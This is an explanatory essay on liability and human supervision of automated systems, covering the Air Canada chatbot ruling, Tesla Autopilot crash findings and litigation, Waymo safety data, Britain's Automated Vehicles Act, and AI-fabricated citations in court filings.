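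To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada pointed to the correct information on the linked page, but it couldn't explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price.

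The airline also argued that its contract terms ruled out the claim. This defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the reduced rate, including taxes and charges. The damages appear to be $10 too low, because the two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36 and the decision uses $1,630.36.

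Business Law Today points out that this isn't a court decision, but it is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A company that produced clear contract terms, or showed that it had tested its chatbot carefully, might do better than Air Canada did.

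### Automated, but still liable

The decision doesn't require a person to approve a chatbot's answers. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and one answer in 1,000 costs a customer $650, for a total loss of $65,000. Having staff check every answer at $2 each would cost $200,000. Even if they caught every mistake, the airline would spend less by leaving the chatbot fully automated and compensating every customer who lost money.

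This is fair only if the customers get the money. If one in ten of them pursues a claim as persistently as Moffatt did, the airline pays $6,500 and the other customers absorb $58,500. The airline then has little financial reason to correct the chatbot. It could do better by letting its complaints staff refund a few hundred dollars themselves. Moffatt waited a year after the representative admitted the mistake, and the only offer from the airline recorded in the decision was a $200 coupon.

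Automation can make bad advice easier to correct. When a human agent gives a customer wrong information over the phone, the airline may have no record of who else received it. The airline can keep all of a chatbot's answers, so once one customer reports a mistake, it can search for everyone who got the same advice and refund them too.

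## Driving assistance and real-time human supervision

The law firm's trip to the courthouse has the highest possible severity because a fatal crash can't be put right, whereas an airline can refund a customer who got bad advice. The chance of one on any given mile is tiny, though. Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) imply that human drivers in four American urban areas had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, excluding freeways. Driving therefore belongs in the cell for improbable but severe harm, for which Singapore's framework has no worked example.

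### Who watches the road

Carmakers and regulators describe automation with six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels differ mainly in who has to watch the road and who has to take over:

| SAE level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps for a moment | The driver | The driver is already in control |
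| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area or set conditions | The car | Nobody has to |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | The car | Nobody has to |

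The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she is still the driver, even with her feet off the pedals, and the car may make a mistake without warning. At Level 3 she can look away until the car alerts her to take over.

Levels 1 and 2 are augmentation by supervision, and Levels 4 and 5 are full automation. Level 3 fits neither description well, because nobody supervises the car while it drives but somebody has to be ready to take over. Level 4 can still involve people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote staff who answer its cars' requests for information in unusual situations, though the software keeps doing the driving.

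### The last eight seconds

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, studied crashes in which Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles or other things at the scene of an earlier incident. The cars were using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Where video existed, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before the crash. The table combines its findings with a calculation for a car travelling at 70 mph on a dry road:

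| Time to impact | Distance left | What happened in the crashes | If the driver brakes hard at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 250 m | The scene came into view | She stops 180 m short |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | No driver had reacted | She stops 86 m short |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | Still no driver had reacted | She hits it at about 23 mph |
| 1 second | 31 m | Autopilot was about to give up control | She hits it at about 52 mph |

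The two middle rows come from eleven crashes with detailed data. In all eleven, the car had recorded the driver's hands on the wheel.

A driver who needs a second and a half to react has to notice the danger almost four seconds before impact to stop in time. She also has to realise that the car isn't going to brake, which is harder than seeing the obstacle. Autopilot usually slows down for traffic, so for the first few seconds a car that has failed to detect a fire engine behaves much like one that is about to brake for it. If she waits to see whether the car brakes, she will probably have too little time to stop.

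When a driver supervises an assistance system, doing nothing has the same effect as approving the car's next movement, and the driver cannot take more time to decide. A law firm can give a lawyer another hour to review a brief because the brief is not filed until the lawyer signs it.

More warning would help, though perhaps less than designers hope. In a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car requested it in non-urgent conditions. People react faster in emergencies, but they may take the wheel before they understand the traffic. A Level 3 car has to request a takeover early enough for its slower drivers or handle the situation safely until they respond.

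### What supervision does to attention

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, worked with MIT to observe 20 drivers. After a month with Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone, as when they started. This suggests that a short test drive of a new system will make drivers seem better at supervising it than they will be with longer use.

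In a later IIHS study, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove 12,161 miles with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Checking for hands on the wheel is therefore a poor way to measure attention. It can set off warnings for drivers who are holding the wheel, and it can miss inattentive ones, since the drivers in the emergency-scene crashes had their hands on the wheel and still didn't react.

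Experience with good automation can make drivers supervise less carefully. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe research in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which may be less capable. They also quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in 2016. McNeill knew far more about the product than most customers, but he became so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

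Partial automation's steady steering and speed control could compensate for drivers' inattention, but when IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW models in 2024, they found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond what simpler safety features already did. One of those features, automatic emergency braking, prevents about half of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, according to Waymo.

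The difference makes sense because, with emergency braking, the person does the routine driving and the machine watches for a rare danger, which it can do for hours. With partial automation, the machine does the routine driving and the person, who can get bored, has to watch for the danger.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people and injuring 49.

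For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could estimate when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The 82% figure covers only crashes that NHTSA reviewed, so it leaves out errors that drivers caught, for example by noticing a stopped truck and braking in time. The share of all Autopilot errors that drivers miss could be far lower, and calculating it would require a count of near misses.

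In another 111 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel far enough cancelled Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, but left the cruise control running. The car kept its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. A driver can therefore fail to supervise the car even while touching the controls if she doesn't know which functions have switched off.

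NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that people could use in many places. Other companies' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted these adjustments and switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver wasn't in control.

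These findings support the conclusion that the design let drivers stop paying attention, but they don't show that Teslas crashed more often with Autopilot on than off. Tesla mostly received automatic data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A crash rate based on those reports would leave out most crashes that didn't set off these devices.

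### The recall and its follow-up

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot for a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added more checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA then closed its investigation of Autopilot. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role. A company can design against misuse it can foresee, so blaming the driver doesn't fully answer criticism of Autopilot.

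On the same day in April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 later crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road.

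### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory damages are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million. The punitive damages, more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, are meant to punish its conduct, so they aren't reduced to match its share of the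 fault.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The other side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). As of 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, so the case isn't a settled precedent.

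Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can deserve punishment for how it designed or sold a car even when the driver is mostly to blame for the crash. The harder question for the appeal is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify $200 million.

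If the award stands, Tesla can't assume that the supervising driver will bear the whole cost of an error. Tesla's own loss per error in the expected-loss formula goes up, which gives it a financial reason to make supervision effective.

### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

Two recent sets of figures compare Waymo's driverless cars with people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for IIHS, while the other figures are the company's own:

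| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison group | All drivers in the same urban areas | Drivers in the same areas, with more weight on the places where Waymo drives most |
| Unreported human crashes | Not added; minor Waymo crashes left out instead | Estimate added for injury crashes |
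| Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% lower | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% lower |

Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving driverless cars, whereas people often don't report theirs. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They included "maybe" cases, which raises Waymo's crash count, and counted 64 crashes in total. The plausible range for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

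The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though this was based on two crashes. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives an overall reduction of about 67%, so pooling the cities hardly distorts the total.

The choice of comparison group matters more than the similar injury results suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this fivefold gap. Most of the rest is presumably because Waymo compares its cars with people driving on busy city streets rather than across the whole urban area. That comparison is fairer if the adjustment is right, but the result then depends on a model of where crashes happen.

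IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to publish theirs. Waymo lets other researchers download its data, and its employees have published the method in peer-reviewed papers.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Empty cars can't explain everything, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

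Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the human rate implied by the IIHS data, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even two could be luck, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Both sets of figures also leave out freeways.

The average driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that used a tougher standard, recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

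A good overall safety record can hide a specific fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a software fix for 2,895 Waymo vehicles after violations involving school buses. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo has to score this fault separately from its overall record because a fleet running the same software can repeat the mistake in every city, whereas a human driver's misjudgment is limited to that driver.

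### Full automation in one city or supervision everywhere

A driverless car can be safer than a supervised one, though a manager reading the grid might assume the opposite because supervision keeps a person involved. Suppose a Level 2 car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of them. One mistake then gets through every 200,000 miles. If a Level 4 car makes such a mistake only once in a million miles, it is five times as safe without supervision. The Level 2 driver would have to catch 99% of the mistakes to match it.

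These rates are invented, but restricting where a system operates is a realistic way to lower its rate. A company can map a city, leave out its freeways, avoid places with snow and expand only after testing. The owner of a Level 2 car, however, can turn the system on wherever it will engage. In one fatal crash that NHTSA reviewed, a Tesla on a rural highway with cross traffic hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path. A rule that kept the system off such roads would have protected the driver even if he wasn't looking.

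The Waymo results make the argument plausible but don't prove it. They compare driverless cars with ordinary driving, and nobody has published crash rates for the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor. The Waymo results also come from only one company. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it didn't publish the mileage needed to compare its cars with ordinary driving.

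Because mileage data is missing, Jang compares types of crash instead, and so can include other companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern looks similar without the largest operator, but the sample is then so small that the ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100. Comparing crash types also doesn't measure how often any of these cars crash.

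The levels on the grid therefore rank how much a person does, and an organisation has to measure safety separately for each combination of system, level and place. For the partner's trip to the courthouse, the firm might reasonably prefer a driverless taxi with a good safety record on those streets to an associate supervising a Level 2 car. The firm would have no such record for a snowy mountain road, where the partner needs somebody to drive.

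### Moving responsibility from the driver to a company

Even a safe driverless car needs someone to be responsible for how it drives. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this the job of an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The government can authorise a car only if it is satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles behind that test must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes people who drive drunk.

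The Act distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, the car has a "user-in-charge", who sits where she could take over. While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

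In the second arrangement, nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The passengers are no more responsible for the driving than passengers in an ordinary taxi.

Regulators can fine the authorised company, require it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself, a concern NHTSA raised about the name "Autopilot".

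None of this would have helped McGee, because a Level 2 system needs a driver who watches the road and so can't be authorised. A British driver who crashed in the same way, while looking for his phone, would still be responsible for the crash. Under the Act, authorisation depends on whether a person has to monitor the car, so a company can't get authorisation for a system that relies on constant supervision and then blame the supervisor when it fails.

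The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Until then, the owner of a private car in Britain can't rely on the new immunity, whatever level of automation the carmaker advertises.

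## Legal work and the duty to check

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation in it, whatever tool wrote the text. Lawyers have no equivalent of the immunity that British law will give the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car. But much legal work, such as reviewing old emails, never reaches a judge, and a firm that kept AI away from all of it because of the risk to its briefs would spend a lot of money on having people do it.

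### Seven tasks on one grid

Here is one way for a commercial law firm to place its tasks. The scores are judgements about an AI system whose work nobody has checked yet:

| Task | Typical error | Likelihood | Severity | Reasonable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents for a lawsuit | Overlooks a relevant email | High | Low for most emails | Full automation, with lawyers checking samples |
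| Comparing two versions of a contract | Misjudges the effect of a changed clause | Moderate | Moderate to high | Software marks the changes; a lawyer approves the explanation |
| Research | Misreads a real case | High | Low until somebody relies on it | Augmentation by approval |
| Drafting | Invents a case or leaves out a good argument | High | Low until the draft leaves the firm | Augmentation by approval |
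| Filing | Sends the court a brief with errors in it | As high as in the draft | High | Augmentation by approval; a lawyer signs |
| Advising a client | Recommends a claim that is out of time | Depends on the question | High | Human control, with AI for background |
| Settling a case | Accepts too little | Hard to measure | High, and usually final | Human control; the client decides |

A draft and a filed brief belong in different rows of the risk matrix, even if their text is identical. The firm can therefore let an AI system write any number of drafts, provided the system does not have permission to file them. The most important check comes after the last edit and before filing, because any edit made after a check can introduce a new error.

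Settlement is difficult to score because often nobody can say what the right answer was. A client might sensibly take $50,000 today over a 60% chance of $100,000 next year if she has rent to pay. An AI system could estimate the 60%, but it can't work out from the case file how much the delay would hurt her.

### Documents that no lawyer reads

In large lawsuits, each side has to search its own records for documents relevant to the dispute. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved using software for this in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Lawyers labelled some documents, and the software used those labels to rank the rest by relevance. The English High Court approved a similar method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016. With both methods, lawyers never read most of the documents the software ranks as irrelevant.

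AI review of legal documents is much cheaper than human review. ComplexDiscovery's *We wanted smarter legal tech but instead got an expensive dependency* (2026) puts the price of AI review at $0.11 to $0.50 per document, compared with $1.50 to $3.00 for human review just two years earlier. For a million documents, that is at most $500,000 instead of at least $1.5 million. The article also argues that law firms mostly keep the gains from legal AI as profit rather than passing them on to clients.

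Price doesn't indicate accuracy, but the firm can measure accuracy by sampling. Suppose the software picks out 100,000 of the million documents, and lawyers find that 50,000 of those are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. The software probably missed about 9,000 relevant documents, so it found about 85% of the relevant ones. Given the size of the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

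A court can accept an email search that misses some relevant messages because the law requires a reasonable search, and human reviewers miss documents too. Most of the missed emails also repeat information found in others. A brief is different because each citation is a separate statement to the judge, so a lawyer can't excuse a fake case on the grounds that most of her other citations are real.

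Sampling doesn't protect against rare, serious errors in document review either. If the software releases a confidential letter between the client and her lawyer to the other side, the harm may be impossible to undo. The firm should have people check anything that might be privileged before it goes out, even if nobody reads the rest.

### Fake cases, real cases and bad arguments

The best-known study of legal research tools is by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. They tested products that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and then writes an answer from what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the study's hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. These rates include answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source that didn't support them, not just answers that cited fake cases.

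Magesh and colleagues published the article in 2025 but ran the tests in 2024, so the rates describe products that suppliers have since changed. They also didn't put the same questions to lawyers, so the study can't show whether an associate would have done better. A firm choosing between a product and an associate could test both on questions from old cases whose answers it already knows.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a more recent test in which Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, evaluated whole briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A brief can contain any of these errors even if all its citations are real.

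Different errors need different checks. The shares below come from an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors documented in court cases, as reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026), and most of the checks come from Hicks:

| Error | Share of documented errors | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | 53% | Looking up the citation |
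| A real case, wrongly described | 26% | Reading the case |
| An invented quotation | 20% | Searching the opinion for the quoted words |
| A case that is no longer good law | – | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| A needless concession or a missing argument | – | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Looking up citations is the check that takes the least work and is easiest to automate. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. But a firm that did only this check would miss almost half of the errors, according to LawDistrict's figures.

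The true share is probably higher, because these are only the errors that somebody noticed. Anyone can quickly show that a cited case doesn't exist, but a missing argument leaves the judge nothing to look up, and the other side has no reason to mention it.

Reading every case is expensive. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to check, the lawyer needs five hours, which would cost $750 at the $150 an hour in the firm's earlier example. Having her write the brief herself was supposed to cost only $600. The comparison is a little unfair, since a careful author has to read the cases too, but a firm that budgets one hour for review gives her only enough time to skim them.

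### What a count of 2,184 cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that it held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill also downloaded the American entries and counted them:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
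| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction recorded | 116 |

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions where the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Most of the American entries involve people without a lawyer, and many record only a warning, so the total of 2,184 is not a count of sanctions against lawyers.

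The count understates how many false citations reach the courts. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), courts probably miss many fabrications, judges don't always mention the ones they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find. Searching harder also turns up more cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 confirmed and suspected British cases by late October, while Charlotin's database had 59 in June.

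A firm can't use the database to estimate the error rate of its own drafting tool or to work out which tools are safest, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and filed without trouble. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) suggests that specialised legal tools are more reliable, on the grounds that mainstream chatbots turn up more often. Among the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill found that about 57 named ChatGPT and 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers. But if lawyers had filed 100,000 briefs written with ChatGPT and 10,000 written with the specialised products, the specialised products would have a much higher rate of entries per brief.

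The trend is also uncertain. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, or tools may have improved. The count may also have fallen because judges have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, or because recent decisions have not reached the database yet.

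### One brief from prompt to filing

A personal injury case in Louisiana shows how a false quotation can get past someone who already knows that the draft is unreliable. According to The Straits Times, a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of the trial:

| Stage | What happened | What would have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Claude produced fabricated quotations | Writing from the opinions themselves |
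| First check | A law clerk caught some fabricated quotations | Treating the whole draft as suspect |
| Correction | The lawyer asked Claude to fix them | Copying the right words from the opinions |
| Filing | The lawyer submitted the new version without reviewing it | Searching each opinion for the quoted words |
| Court | Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven false or misrepresented quotations | Too late |

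The clerk's check worked, but the lawyer then produced a new document that nobody checked. At five minutes each, checking the seven quotations would have taken 35 minutes. Just looking up the citations might not have helped, because the false quotations were attributed to previous court rulings and a lookup only confirms that a ruling exists. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

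In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the opinions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of admitting the error. Asking the same chatbot to confirm a case is a poor check, because whatever led it to invent the case may also lead it to invent proof that the case exists.

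Deleting a fake citation isn't enough either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill. The largest penalty against a lawyer in the American data, about $110,000, was in the same case.

A firm also can't count on the judge to catch errors it misses. Charlotin lists a Georgia criminal case in which both the prosecutor and the trial judge relied on false material, and the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that didn't exist.

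### Better tools and bigger firms

These errors also occur with AI tools made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. His filings contained two false quotations and a fabricated secondary source. According to Charlotin, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit disqualified him from the case without pay and referred him to the bar. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

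In England the leading case is *Ayinde* (2025), in which a barrister and a solicitor put false citations before the High Court in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. Both faced an application to make them pay the costs they had wasted, and the court referred them to their regulators, according to Mondaq's *AI In Legal Practice* (2026). The court made clear that blaming AI would be no defence. The law firm CMS concludes from the case that firms should name the tools they allow, say which client data may go into each, check AI research against authoritative sources, and record who reviewed and signed off each document.

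Rules like these help only if people follow them. In May 2026 the High Court published its judgment in *Cork v Smith*, which concerned errors by a newly qualified solicitor at Pinsent Masons, a large international firm. The firm had the money for good safeguards and had recently invested in AI training (New Law Journal, 2026). A junior lawyer is also poorly placed to catch a mistake in fluent text, because she may not have read enough real judgments to notice a strange one. A partner with 20 years of practice in the field might notice it in a minute, but only if the firm has her read the draft.

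### The duties that stay with the lawyer

The American Bar Association (ABA) dealt with generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. ABA opinions are advice, and the states make the binding rules, but most of those rules follow the ABA's model. Four duties matter most for the grid:

- **Competence.** The lawyer has to understand the tool well enough to know what it's likely to get wrong.
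- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on how the firm may use AI, and they answer for how they oversee the people who use it.
- **Candour.** The lawyer must not mislead the court and has to correct a false statement once she learns of it.
- **Signature.** In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it.

The amount of checking can vary. Vaquill quotes the ABA's view that verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", which is close to the reasoning behind a risk matrix. A lawyer may glance at an AI summary of a meeting and spend a day checking a brief, but her responsibility doesn't shrink when she checks less. On the firm's earlier figures, filing briefs unread became the cheapest choice once the tool's error rate fell below about 0.83%, but these duties apply at any error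 rate.

Candour affects the penalty as well. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court also suggested that early disclosure might have reduced the penalty. The median recorded monetary penalty for American lawyers is $3,000, so suspension and the loss of clients are probably stronger deterrents.

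Courts disagree on whether AI needs its own rules. The Fifth Circuit proposed but didn't adopt a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked the text, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). UNC Law Library describes a newer state rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The state rule seems better because it applies to fake cases from any source. The database doesn't identify the tool in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, so a rule that depends on knowing about the software would be hard to enforce.

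In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI, after 42 reports in a year. According to Mondaq's summary of the notice, AI doesn't reduce or transfer a solicitor's responsibilities. New provisions on AI and supervision are also set to enter the official statement of what a competent solicitor must be able to do, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026).

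The SRA's other concern is confidentiality, which a risk matrix built around wrong answers can miss. If an associate pastes a client's medical records into a chatbot that keeps them, the harm happens before the chatbot answers, and a partner could check every line of the answer without discovering it. The firm therefore has to score the risk of what goes into the tool separately from the risk of what comes out. Even paid tools may lack the necessary protections.

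### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps small businesses and others recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. In the process described in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can issue the claim, answer the defence, and prepare the bundle of documents and written argument for trial.

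The most important restriction is that Garfield can't propose relevant case law, which the SRA describes as a high-risk area for language models. A firm that drafts appeals could hardly work under this limit, but a plumber with an unpaid invoice mainly has to prove that he did the work and that the customer owes him the money. Narrowing the task prevents the best-known legal AI error without relying on a tired reviewer to catch it.

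It is less clear how much advice the system gives. Legal Futures reports that it tells users whether they have a claim, while Legal Era reports that the firm's website rules out advice on the merits of a case. Both could be true if the system checks only basic requirements, such as the time limit, and doesn't predict who would win. But users who are told they have a claim could easily assume that it is likely to succeed.

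Garfield takes no step without the client's approval, so the client is the human in the loop. Clients can check facts such as the invoice date and the sum owed better than any lawyer could, but they probably can't tell whether the system chose the right procedure. The firm relies on its own staff for that, including four solicitors and a barrister. At the launch, co-founder Philip Young said he was monitoring every document the system produced and would later move to checking samples according to risk. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

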